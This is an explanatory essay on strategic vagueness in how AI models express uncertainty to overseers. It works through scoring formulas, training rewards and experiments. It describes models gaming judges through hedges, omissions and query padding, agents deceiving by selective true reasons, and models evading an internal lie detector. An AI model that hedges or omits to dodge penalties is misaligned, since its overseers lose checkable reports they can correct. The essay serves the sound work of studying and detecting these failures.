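# Strategic vagueness in how AI systems express uncertainty to human overseers

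## Hedging, vagueness and statements that can be checked

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "possibly" or "I think". People hedge when they are unsure, but also because a weakened claim does them less harm if it turns out false, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, their review of how people and machines express uncertainty. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, hedge too. They have no reputation to protect, but developers train them with scores, and a model that loses points for wrong answers can keep its points by writing something nobody could show to be wrong. Strategic vagueness is vagueness that appears because it earns a better score or reaction than a clear statement would, whether or not the model has anything like intent.

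Vagueness is a problem for the overseer, the person or program that reads an AI system's output to judge, correct or approve it, because an overseer can only correct a claim that is definite enough to be wrong.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can use tools and carry out work over many steps) has rewritten part of the payment code for an online shop. Before the new code goes live, the agent's supervisor asks whether the change is safe. The shop's engineers can tell from a log which failed payments the change caused. Here are five answers the agent might give.

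| Kind of statement | The agent's answer | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | "No payment will fail in the first week because of this change." | One such failure |
| Claim with a number | "There is a 90% chance that no payment will fail in the first week because of this change." | No single week could; a long run of 90% answers could, if far more or far fewer than 90% of them came true |
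| Claim with a probability word | "It is likely that no payment will fail in the first week because of this change." | The same long run, once someone has fixed the range that "likely" covers |
| Imprecise but clear claim | "Between 0 and 50 payments will fail in the first week because of this change." | A 51st failure |
| Vague statement | "There may be some issues in certain cases." | Nothing that anyone could name in advance |

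A claim is checkable if someone can say beforehand what would show it to be right or wrong. Unhedged claims, numerical estimates and ranges all meet this test. A claim that uses "likely" meets it only if the word has been defined, because readers differ widely over what such words mean.

One of the vague answer's two faults is the word "may". In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who ran forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence community, complains that newspaper pundits make dramatic predictions without specifying conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can score them. His example in *Vague verbiage in forecasting* is a forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. If no aliens come, the forecaster still wasn't wrong, because "may" also allows for "may not".

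Even without the "may", the sentence can't always be checked. Suppose the agent had written "There will be some issues in certain cases", and the log for the week records three payments that went through ten minutes late. The supervisor can't tell from the log whether a late payment counts as an issue. Philosophers call this second fault vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a vague term as one with borderline cases, where no amount of further inquiry would tell us whether the term applies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which we can confirm or refute by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which can stay unclear even after we count. The supervisor's question is vague too, because "safe" has borderline cases. The flat claim in the table is checkable only because it replaces "safe" with something that can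 be counted in the log.

The range "between 0 and 50" is broad rather than vague because it has an exact limit at 50, though people would call it vague in everyday speech. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes the difference in terms of possible worlds: a claim commits the speaker to the actual world being in a certain set, and a less precise claim commits the speaker to a larger set. The paper's system uses this idea to express a model's uncertainty by broadening its claims. It asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers, starts from the most common one and adds the nearest others until the set meets an accuracy target. If a model asked when Brexit happened mostly answers 2020 but sometimes 2019 or 2016, the system would add 2019 first and produce a broader claim that someone can still look up.

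### Calibrated, faithful, informative

There are at least three things to want from a statement of uncertainty, and they come apart more easily than one might expect.

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. If the agent gives each of 200 code changes a 90% chance of going through without a failed payment, about 180 of them should do so. Calibration is a property of the agent's whole record, not of any single answer.

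Informativeness is how much a statement narrows the reader's existing expectations. "Between 0 and 50" gives the supervisor more information than "between 0 and 5,000", but is more likely to be false. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) found in three studies that people who rank estimates weigh accuracy against informativeness, and will give up some accuracy for a narrower estimate.

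A perfectly calibrated record can still fail to show which answers are more likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Our agent could do the same by writing "90%" under every change it makes, if nine in ten of its changes are harmless. This would not help the supervisor decide which 20 of the 200 changes to hold back.

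Faithful hedging is hedging that matches the model's own internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this into a score. For each assertion in an answer they take two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion, judging by the wording alone. Confidence comes from asking the model the same question 20 more times and taking the share of new answers that do not contradict the original. Then

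faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose the agent says that no payment will fail, and on 20 further tries it contradicts this 8 times, so its confidence is 0.6. The flat claim, with decisiveness close to 1, scores about 0.6 for faithfulness. "There is a 90% chance" scores 0.7, and "there is a 60% chance" scores 1. Hedging too much or too little lowers the score.

None of this checks whether the payments work. If all 20 further answers agree, the flat claim is perfectly faithful, but payments may still fail on the first morning. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can prevent them. The agent that writes "90%" under everything has the reverse problem. Its record is calibrated, but "90%" overstates its confidence on a change where that confidence is 0.6.

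This measure works poorly for the vague answer, because a faithfulness score needs an assertion that something could contradict. Hardly anything the agent could write on another try would contradict "there may be some issues in certain cases", so the agent's measured confidence in that statement would be near 1 whatever it thought of the payment code.

### Refusing, not knowing, leaving out

An agent can also fail to answer without being vague. It can refuse ("I can't approve code for release"), say that it doesn't know ("I don't know whether payments will fail"), or omit something, for instance by reporting that every automated test passed without mentioning that no test covers refunds.

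When an AI system refuses or says "I don't know", the supervisor at least knows that they have no answer. Jiang and colleagues treat abstaining as the broadest possible claim, one that commits to the set of all possible worlds. People seem to abstain when they can't give a useful answer with enough confidence. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) found that respondents with little knowledge often gave more precise answers than their confidence justified, so as to say something useful, and that a "don't know" option let them avoid this conflict. But abstaining can also withhold many correct answers, which is a decent reason to want hedged ones. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong had to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%.

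Omission is harder to spot, since every sentence can be true. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated office in which AI agents assign work for their employees. Two employees have privately told colleagues that they refuse to work with a third, and the agents, which can read those messages, are pressed to explain their choices. Of 135 agents that pursued the private preference, 107 either made false claims or offered a true consideration as though it were the real reason. Taraz and colleagues count the latter as deception by selection and emphasis. They count an agent as honest if it keeps to its position and declines to explain it.

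Vagueness sits awkwardly among these. It looks like an answer, as an omission does, and it contains about as much information as a refusal.

### How training shapes an answer

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of human writing, and it picks up hedges along with everything else. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes the usual next steps. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the chat model generates answers, and training adjusts it towards those that the reward model rates highly. These steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

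*The Polite Liar* argues that human raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so RLHF produces models that assert things boldly. If that is right, RLHF often works against hedging. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT got 67% of its answers about news articles wrong and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

When a question has a known answer, a program can score the response instead of a model of human taste. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for anything else, so a vague answer counts as wrong. For open-ended work, developers often use another language model as the judge, sometimes with a list of written criteria, and vague answers can more easily avoid a penalty. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models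 that learn to satisfy the literal wording of a criterion while missing its point. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, cuts the reward for any caption with too many hedges to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes and applies a widely used training method in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question, eight in that paper. Each answer gets a score, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If our agent is trained this way, with a judge that takes off points for false forecasts but not for "there may be some issues in certain cases", the vague answers score higher than the confident wrong ones whenever payments do fail. Expected scores determine how often this happens and when it outweighs the points for a clear correct answer.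 If it happens often enough, vagueness becomes a habit, and no step in the process requires the model to plan anything.

### Two senses of "strategic"

In the weak sense, vagueness is strategic if training selected it because it scored well. Tetlock's pundits are a fair human parallel. He calls their vagueness a "survival skill" that protects their credibility in a world full of surprises. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) list strategic vagueness, separately from refusals, among ten covert ways a language model can steer its users. They describe its aim as plausible deniability, but allow that such patterns can emerge from training either by design or unintentionally.

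Evidence for the weak sense has to come from comparing two copies of the same model, trained under rewards that differ only in how they treat vague answers, to see whether vagueness rises in one and not the other. Even then, a rise in vagueness can have other causes. Sahoo and Shenk trained a small model on legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%. The reward for length also pushed responses up against a hard limit, and the answer was supposed to come last, so Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned a preference against committing or its answers were cut off.

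Vagueness can also be hard to recognise. Srivastav and colleagues had three AI security researchers label 40 responses, half of them from a set-up built to be evasive. Agreement between the three was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 or more for seven of the other nine behaviours. The majority verdict was still right every time.

In the strong sense of strategic vagueness, the model represents a clearer answer and withholds it. If the agent tells its supervisor about "some issues", its internal state would have to contain something like "refunds will fail". The message alone can't show this, because an agent that knew nothing about refunds could write the same words. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and watches for a stronger reaction. Dingeto gives a model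 several candidate answers and uses its internal activity to identify which one it treats as correct. Across eight models instructed to hide what they knew, the method recovered the hidden answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models could not answer.

That is encouraging, but these models had been told or trained to conceal, and Dingeto grants that a model trained to evade the method can defeat it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, for free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as readings of the model's internal state. Finding the knowledge also does not prove that the model is withholding it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model internally ranked the right answer perfectly but almost never produced it, even over a great many tries, which could just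 as well be a failure to generate the answer.

So testing for vagueness in the strong sense also requires a control condition, in which the same agent is asked about the same change but has nothing to lose by answering clearly. It should then give a clear answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, complains that many studies skip this step and never rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a model following its instructions. For example, an agent told to be cautious will probably sound cautious.

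A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of intent. The agents in *Trilemma* often noted facts that contradicted their own claims, then concluded that the claims were not false. Taraz and colleagues therefore leave intent out of their definition of deception and judge an agent by what it leads others to believe.

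## Why a penalty for error can reward vagueness

Suppose a grader scores the shop's agent once the week's payment log is complete. The definite claim "No payment will fail in the first week because of this change" earns 1 point if it is right and loses L points if it is wrong. A hedged answer, such as "There may be some issues in certain cases", earns h points either way. Which answer scores better depends on how sure the agent is and how the grader scores the hedge.

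### The break-even point

Let p be the chance that the flat claim is right. The agent gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so

expected score of the claim = p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L.

The hedge brings in h for certain. The claim is the better bet when p(1 + L) − L is greater than h, which rearranges to

p > (h + L) / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong claim (L) | Points for a hedge (h) | The claim pays only if p is above |
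|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

With no penalty and no credit for hedging, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 3, the agent must be more than 75% sure before a claim scores better than a hedge, and if hedging earns half a point, it must be more than 87.5% sure. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that no payment will fail. With the same penalty, its claim earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, which is better than a hedge that earns nothing but worse than one that earns half a point. With the same knowledge, the agent therefore tells the supervisor what it expects only when hedging earns no credit.

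The second row has no penalty for errors, but vagueness is still the better choice for an agent that is less than 50% sure, because hedging earns half a point.

A high threshold can be appropriate. If a false all-clear costs the shop three times as much as a correct one saves, the supervisor should want the agent to write "I don't know" when its confidence is below 75%. But the formula treats "I don't know" and a vague answer alike, because each earns a fixed score regardless of the outcome. Only the grader can distinguish them, by scoring them differently. The training scheme in *Honesty over Accuracy* penalises a vague answer as wrong but not "I don't know", which in effect sets h to −L for vague answers. The threshold for making a claim instead of giving a vague answer then drops to 0, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than a vague answer, while "I don't know" still scores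 better on average than a claim that is too risky.

That works when there is one correct answer to compare with. A judge that checks an open-ended report for mistakes won't find one in "some issues in certain cases", and may well give it full marks. The bottom row of the table shows this case, where committing to a specific claim never raises the score.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models belong in the top row. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its criteria "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

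Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so on a test, guessing scores about 1/365 of a point more on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models that know the same things. One admits when it is unsure, and the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher, so developers who want to rank well have a reason to train models to guess. This encourages bluffs that are specific rather than vague, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would have been safer.

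Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t into the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the formula above with h = 0 and L = t/(1 − t), which makes the break-even point exactly t. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

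The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers, because without a stated threshold there is no agreed way to judge whether a cautious model is better than a bold one. They want these thresholds built into the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which grades software patches, since an extra test for hallucinations won't outweigh dozens that reward guessing.

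Penalizing errors is a decent answer to bluffing, but it increases the risk of vagueness. When errors lose points, an unsure model does best with an answer that can't be wrong, and "I don't know" is only one such answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" don't cover every answer, and that models can also hedge, leave out details or ask a question back. They don't say how to score these answers. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.75 and a lenient judge gives 0.2 points for a well-worded hedge. The model then needs confidence above 0.8 for a clear claim to be its best option, and below that the hedge always scores higher than "I don't know".

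### Full marks for "No comment"

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" passes, so a model that gave this answer to every question would be rated perfectly truthful. In the formula, L is 0 and h is 1, so the hedge gets full credit and no claim can score higher.

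Lin and colleagues saw this problem and separately scored whether each answer was informative. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged care, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%. Changing the prompt significantly changed how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the prompts that made it more truthful seem to have done so mostly by making it say less. GPT-3 is now an old model, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on which model is tested.

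Scoring informativeness catches refusals more reliably than it catches vagueness. Lin and colleagues define an informative answer as one that reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. A vague answer such as "some issues in certain cases" barely does this, but in practice raters may apply a looser standard. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) includes the instructions its raters used for TruthfulQA. Under these instructions, "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative, while "They grow" is false but informative "because it tries to answer the question". A vague sentence that stays on topic also tries to answer the question, so raters could mark it as both truthful and informative.

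### Scoring the number

The supervisor could instead make the agent state a probability and score that. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the agent believes there is a 0.7 chance that no payment will fail. If it says 0.7, its loss is 0.3² = 0.09 when it turns out right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it turns out wrong, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it plays safe and says 0.5, the loss is 0.25 either way. If it blusters and says 0.99, the expected loss is about 0.29. In general, an agent that believes p and says q should expect

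loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The agent can't change the first term, which depends only on its belief. The second term is zero when the agent says what it believes and positive otherwise. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and researchers have begun to use such rules as training rewards.

Saying 0.5 here is much like the hedge in the earlier scheme, because the loss is the same whatever happens. But that loss is now 0.25, which is high enough that it is never lower than the expected loss from giving an honest probability p. That expected loss is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

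This protection has limits. If the agent can skip questions without penalty, it does best by skipping all of them, since any probability short of certainty risks some loss. Assigning a loss of 0.25 to each skipped question would fix that. The agent can also keep its loss low by choosing easy claims. "There is a 99% chance that fewer than 5,000 payments will fail" has an expected loss of about 0.01 if the agent believes it, but gives the supervisor almost no information. A proper scoring rule removes the gain from misstating a probability but not the gain from choosing an easy claim, so someone other than the agent should choose the claims.

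### Elastic words

The rule also requires a numerical probability, and a word like "likely" doesn't provide one until somebody assigns it a number. If they do this after the event, they can choose a number that fits the outcome, so the speaker is unlikely to be penalized.

Tetlock calls vague language about probability elastic. A forecaster who says there is "a fair chance" of an event can later claim the phrase meant well over 50% if the event happens, or well under 50% if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 70% can't reinterpret the number, and audiences tend to count the forecast as a mistake if the event doesn't happen, even though it gave that outcome a 30% chance.

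Suppose listeners will accept any reading of "a fair chance" from 30% to 80%, and the forecaster picks the reading afterwards. If the event happens, they claim to have meant 80%, and the squared error is 0.04. If it doesn't, they claim to have meant 30%, and the error is 0.09. For a forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.055, about a quarter of the 0.21 they would expect from stating 70%. Under these assumptions, stating an honest number gives a lower expected loss only when the forecaster's belief is below about 9% or above about 96%.

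An AI system gains nothing from using a vague word for uncertainty if the overseer fixes the word's meaning in advance. But an overseer who interprets the word charitably gives the system that advantage, often without noticing, because each interpretation seems reasonable at the time.

### When speaker and listener want different things

So far the listener has been a grader with fixed habits. Economists usually assume a listener who understands the speaker's incentives, and they still find that speakers withhold information. In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests, the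 more the receiver can learn.

At the shop, the supervisor has to decide what share of customers gets the new payment code in the first week. The agent knows the best share, but the supervisor considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely to be the best. The supervisor wants exactly the best share, but the agent's reward favours a wide release, so the agent always wants 10 percentage points more. If the supervisor believed the agent's exact figures, the agent would add 10 points to each one, and a supervisor who worked this out would stop believing them.

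Two messages can still be credible, "below 30%" and "above 30%". The supervisor responds to each with the middle of its interval, 15% for the first and 65% for the second. If the best share is exactly 30%, the agent wants 40%, which is equally far from both responses. The agent prefers the first response when the best share is below 30% and the second when it is above, so it has no reason to lie about which side the share is on. If the agent wanted only 5 points more than the supervisor, three messages could be credible. At 25 points or more, the supervisor can learn nothing from the agent. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist.

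Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, uses "vague" only for terms with no sharp limit, such as "tall" and "probably". "Below 30%" is imprecise, but it has a sharp limit, so it is not vague in this sense.

Lipman asks why anyone would use vague words when speaker and listener want the same thing. In the model, a vague speaker uses a word somewhat at random, so a listener who hears "tall" can't tell which heights it covers. If mixing two ways of using the word gave the best result the pair could achieve, each way on its own would have to give that result too, or the speaker would drop the worse one. So some precise language always does at least as well as a vague one.

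Suppose a driver has to pick out a stranger among three people at an airport, and the person describing the stranger has only two words for height. The describer does best to use one word for heights below the population's median and the other for heights above it. The driver then picks the shortest or the tallest person, depending on the word, and is right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess.

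Lipman concludes that the model must be missing something, since people clearly find vague words useful. Speakers may have no precise beliefs to report, or they may be unable to foresee how the listener will use the information, which is why contracts contain phrases like "with all due speed". Either reason could lead an AI agent to be vague without trying to protect itself.

Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, reply to Lipman with a different account, in which a vague word can be strictly more informative than a precise one. Lipman answers that this assumes speakers find it harder to report their probabilities directly. That difficulty seems a weaker excuse for vagueness in a language model, which can write "70%" as easily as "likely", although writing a number doesn't guarantee that it reflects a settled belief.

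Vagueness is easier to explain when interests conflict. In *Intentional Vagueness*, Blume and Board (2008) assume a noisy language, in which the same message isn't always interpreted the same way. Speakers then often choose messages that are less precise than necessary, and in the equilibria Blume and Board consider stable, this vagueness increases as the conflict grows. It can leave both sides better off, because a noisy language softens the conflict between them. So if an agent's reward diverges from what its supervisor wants, we should expect the agent to be vaguer, but not every vague answer will harm the supervisor.

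### Vagueness in the laboratory

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, tested whether people prefer vagueness to lying. They had 96 people, mostly students, play a two-player game for 21 rounds. In each round, a leader learned whether a joint project was worth 0, 0.75 or 1.5 and decided whether to contribute. In two of the game's three versions, the leader also sent a message about the value. The follower saw the leader's decision and any message, then decided whether to contribute.

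At the middle value, each player gets 90 points if both contribute and 40 if neither does. But a follower who lets the leader contribute alone gets 100, so the leader would rather the follower didn't know the value.

When leaders had to name a single value, they told the truth in 28% of the middle-value cases and lied in the rest, including 63% in which they claimed 1.5. In the other version, they could also name several values or send a blank message, and they did so in 40% of the middle-value cases. False claims of 1.5 fell to 28%. The share of leaders who named the true value hardly changed, so the vague messages mostly replaced lies.

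The message "0.75 or 1.5" should also have given the leaders away. When the project was worth 1.5, they said so exactly in 78% of cases, so the vague message was a fairly good sign that the value was 0.75, but followers didn't treat it as one. If the leader had contributed, followers contributed 71% of the time after "0.75 or 1.5", 79% after a blank message and 87% after "1.5". Serra-Garcia and colleagues found no significant difference between these rates, but each version had only four separate groups of players, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

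In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) made lying impossible, so the only alternatives to vagueness were silence and the exact truth. Their 158 participants played 15 rounds in pairs. The sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5 and earned more the higher the receiver guessed, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. In one version, the sender could send any range that contained the true number. In the other, the sender could send only the exact number or nothing.

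When ranges were allowed, senders with a 2 most often sent "2 to 5", and the pattern was the same for almost every other number. A college ranked tenth does the same thing when it calls itself a top-ten college. A wary receiver should guess the bottom of the range, while a naive one guesses the middle. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive. When senders gave a range or stayed silent, the average guess was a quarter of the way up the range of possible numbers, but the true number was only about an eighth of the way up.

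With ranges banned, senders disclosed something in only 52% of rounds, down from 75%. Even so, naive receivers made smaller mistakes, though the evidence that the ban helped other receivers is weaker. For all receivers together, the improvement was significant only after Deversi and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 70% of rounds in which senders had played as the theory predicts.

The ranges in both experiments are imprecise but clear, by the definitions used earlier for AI answers. Neither experiment tested a phrase like "a fair chance", which would presumably have made evasion even easier.

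### From players to trained models

The break-even formula applies unchanged to a trained model, because training favours whatever scores better on average. A judge that takes a vague answer at face value corresponds to the naive receivers.

A chat model in training has one advantage over the human senders in the Munich experiment of Deversi and colleagues. Receivers in that experiment grew more suspicious over the 15 rounds, and senders had to adjust. A reward model usually stays fixed while a chat model trains against it, so a phrase that gets an undeserved high score will keep getting one until a developer notices.

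The comparison is weaker for lying. Serra-Garcia and colleagues explain their leaders' behaviour partly by a dislike of lying, which made vagueness attractive to people who could have claimed 1.5. The formula has no term for that dislike. The score depends on the chance that the grader will mark the claim right, and if the grader misses errors, that is higher than the chance that the claim is right. A careless grader might therefore push a model towards confident falsehoods, while a careful grader who favours hedges might push it towards vagueness.

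People in these games also knew the payoffs and responded to them, which language models often fail to do. *Honesty over Accuracy* told 11 leading models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, that a wrong answer carried a penalty of anywhere from 1 to 100 points. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and kept getting more than 10% of answers wrong, even where saying "I don't know" to everything would have scored better. Small models did learn to abstain when the penalty was part of their training. The thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose may therefore do little as an instruction unless developers also train models on them.

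Training can also reward only what a model writes. If a model answers every question about a birthday with an exact date, training never scores "sometime in autumn", however many points that answer would have earned.

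## What different training rewards do to hedging

Few experiments have tried to make a model vague. Most of what we know about how training affects hedging comes from work with other aims, such as reducing false claims or pleasing customers, in which researchers also noticed hedging. Some of the rewards used in this work punish errors and others measure human approval, and they don't all change hedging in the same direction.

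### Captions full of "possibly"

The clearest numbers come from *ClaimDiff-RL*, which trained an image captioner. It fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to imitate long captions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 images, with eight captions for each image.

Gemini 3 Pro also did the scoring. It received the image, the new caption and a reference caption of its own, listed the points on which the two captions differed, and checked each point against the image. A false claim cost 1.6, an omitted detail 1.25 and a lapse of style 1. The reward then compared the two captions' totals:

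reward = ½ − ½ × (new caption's errors − reference's errors) / (1.6 × number of differences).

Suppose the judge finds five differences. The new caption calls a bar a café (1.6) and leaves out a parked bicycle (1.25), while the reference caption makes one false claim (1.6). The reward is about 0.42. If the new caption had said "a café or a bar" and the judge had accepted it, the reward would have been 0.52.

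The researchers saw this coming and built in two defences. The judge's instructions say to treat "A or B" or "possibly A" as an error when the image clearly supports one answer, and to accept it when the image really is ambiguous. A separate program then counts hedges by matching the caption against a fixed list, which includes "possibly", "might be", "around", "hard to tell" and choices between two colours or objects. Each caption gets one free hedge per 90 words. Beyond that,

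discounted reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × hedges over the allowance),

so each extra hedge removes just under 10% of the reward.

In the café example, one hedge over the allowance lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.47. If the judge lets hedges pass, hedging over the allowance is then better than a flat claim only when the captioner is less than about 50% sure of "café". Within the allowance, a hedge that the judge lets pass never scores worse than a flat claim.

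The trained captioner used 0.89 hedges per 100 words with the discount and 1.75 without it, or roughly two versus four hedges in a 250-word caption. The lower rate is just under the free allowance of 1.1 per 100 words, as one would expect from a captioner that hedges about as much as it can without penalty.

The captioner was almost as accurate without the extra hedges. On 160 test images, it made 1.52 false claims per image with the discount and 1.60 without it, and left out 0.80 and 0.76 important facts, respectively. But the count of false claims favors vague captions, because it excludes claims that can't be confirmed or refuted from the image. "Possibly a café" could easily fall into that category, so the count may miss some of the wrong guesses that the captioner hedged.

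These two runs, which differed only in the discount, come close to a proper test for strategic vagueness in the weak sense. As expected, they show that a discount on hedges reduces hedging. They don't show that punishing errors increased it, because *ClaimDiff-RL* gives no hedging rate for the captioner before reinforcement learning. The captioner had learned its style from Gemini and may already have used 1.75 hedges per 100 words. But the judge's rule against needless hedging applied in both runs, so the higher figure may understate how much hedging a judge without that rule would produce.

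### Queries that cover several meanings

In a stranger case, from a team at TikTok, the hedging grew during training. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites what people type into a video search box, using the last video they watched as a clue to what they mean. Nobody can specify the perfect rewrite, so the reward comes from the program that ranks videos in the live search engine. A rewrite gets a higher reward if that program rates it a better match for videos that people clicked on than for videos they ignored.

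In a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week while the reward kept improving. The team found that the rewriter had learned to add clauses naming several things the user might want. In a hypothetical example, if someone typed "jaguar speed" after a wildlife video, it might rewrite the query as "jaguar speed animal running car top speed". The ranking program scores videos slightly higher when they share words with the query, and the videos people clicked covered more meanings than the ones they ignored. Naming more meanings therefore raised the scores of the clicked videos and barely changed those of the ignored ones.

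Many rewrites also reached the system's limit of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The ranking program processed only the first 30, so there was no penalty for going over.

To discourage long rewrites that covered extra meanings, Wen and colleagues added a small penalty for rewrites longer than 25 tokens and another for those that hit the 30-token limit. Together, the penalties take away only about 3% of the reward for a rewrite that hits the limit. The team trained two rewriters on the same week of data. With the penalties, 38% of rewrites hit the limit and the average length was 22.9 tokens, compared with 82% and 27.6 tokens without them. The match with clicked videos was also slightly better with the penalties, so by then the extra meanings weren't helping.

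Such a small penalty probably worked because the rewriter produces 30 rewrites of each query, and training favours the best two over the worst two. A 3% difference can decide which rewrites those are. If a judge scores safe wording slightly higher, training should favour that wording for the same reason.

Unlike *ClaimDiff-RL*, this case shows a trend over time, but in length rather than hedging. The team found the hedging by reading the rewrites and reports no rate for it. A search query also isn't a claim that someone could call wrong, and a ranking program reads it. The case does show that a model can learn to cover several possibilities because the scorer rewards it, even when the system's developers wanted the opposite.

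### Saying less instead

A model that is penalized for errors can also reduce its penalty by making fewer claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested three sets of error penalties, none of which penalized hedged errors less.

| Cost of a false claim | Cost of an omission | False claims per image | Missing facts per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

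As false claims became more expensive relative to omissions, the captioner made fewer of them and left more out.

The effect was more drastic when the judge gave each caption a single mark from 0 to 10, and captions quickly became much shorter. When the judge also had no reference caption, the captioner's score for counting objects correctly fell from 44.1 to 31.1 out of 100. The judge's instructions in these runs included a line about penalising strategic hedging, but this evidently didn't stop the captioner from leaving things out to avoid losing marks.

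Part of the trouble may be that omissions are hard to see. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Gemini graded the same captions, their counts of false claims correlated at 0.54, but their counts of missing facts correlated at only 0.33. If a judge catches false claims more reliably than omissions, rewards based on its scores can train a model to leave out facts rather than risk getting them wrong.

Readers may lose nothing when a model says less, though, if the missing claims were wrong. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward they call Binary RAR. Another model compares the whole answer with documents from the web. The answer earns 1 if it contradicts nothing in them and 0 otherwise.

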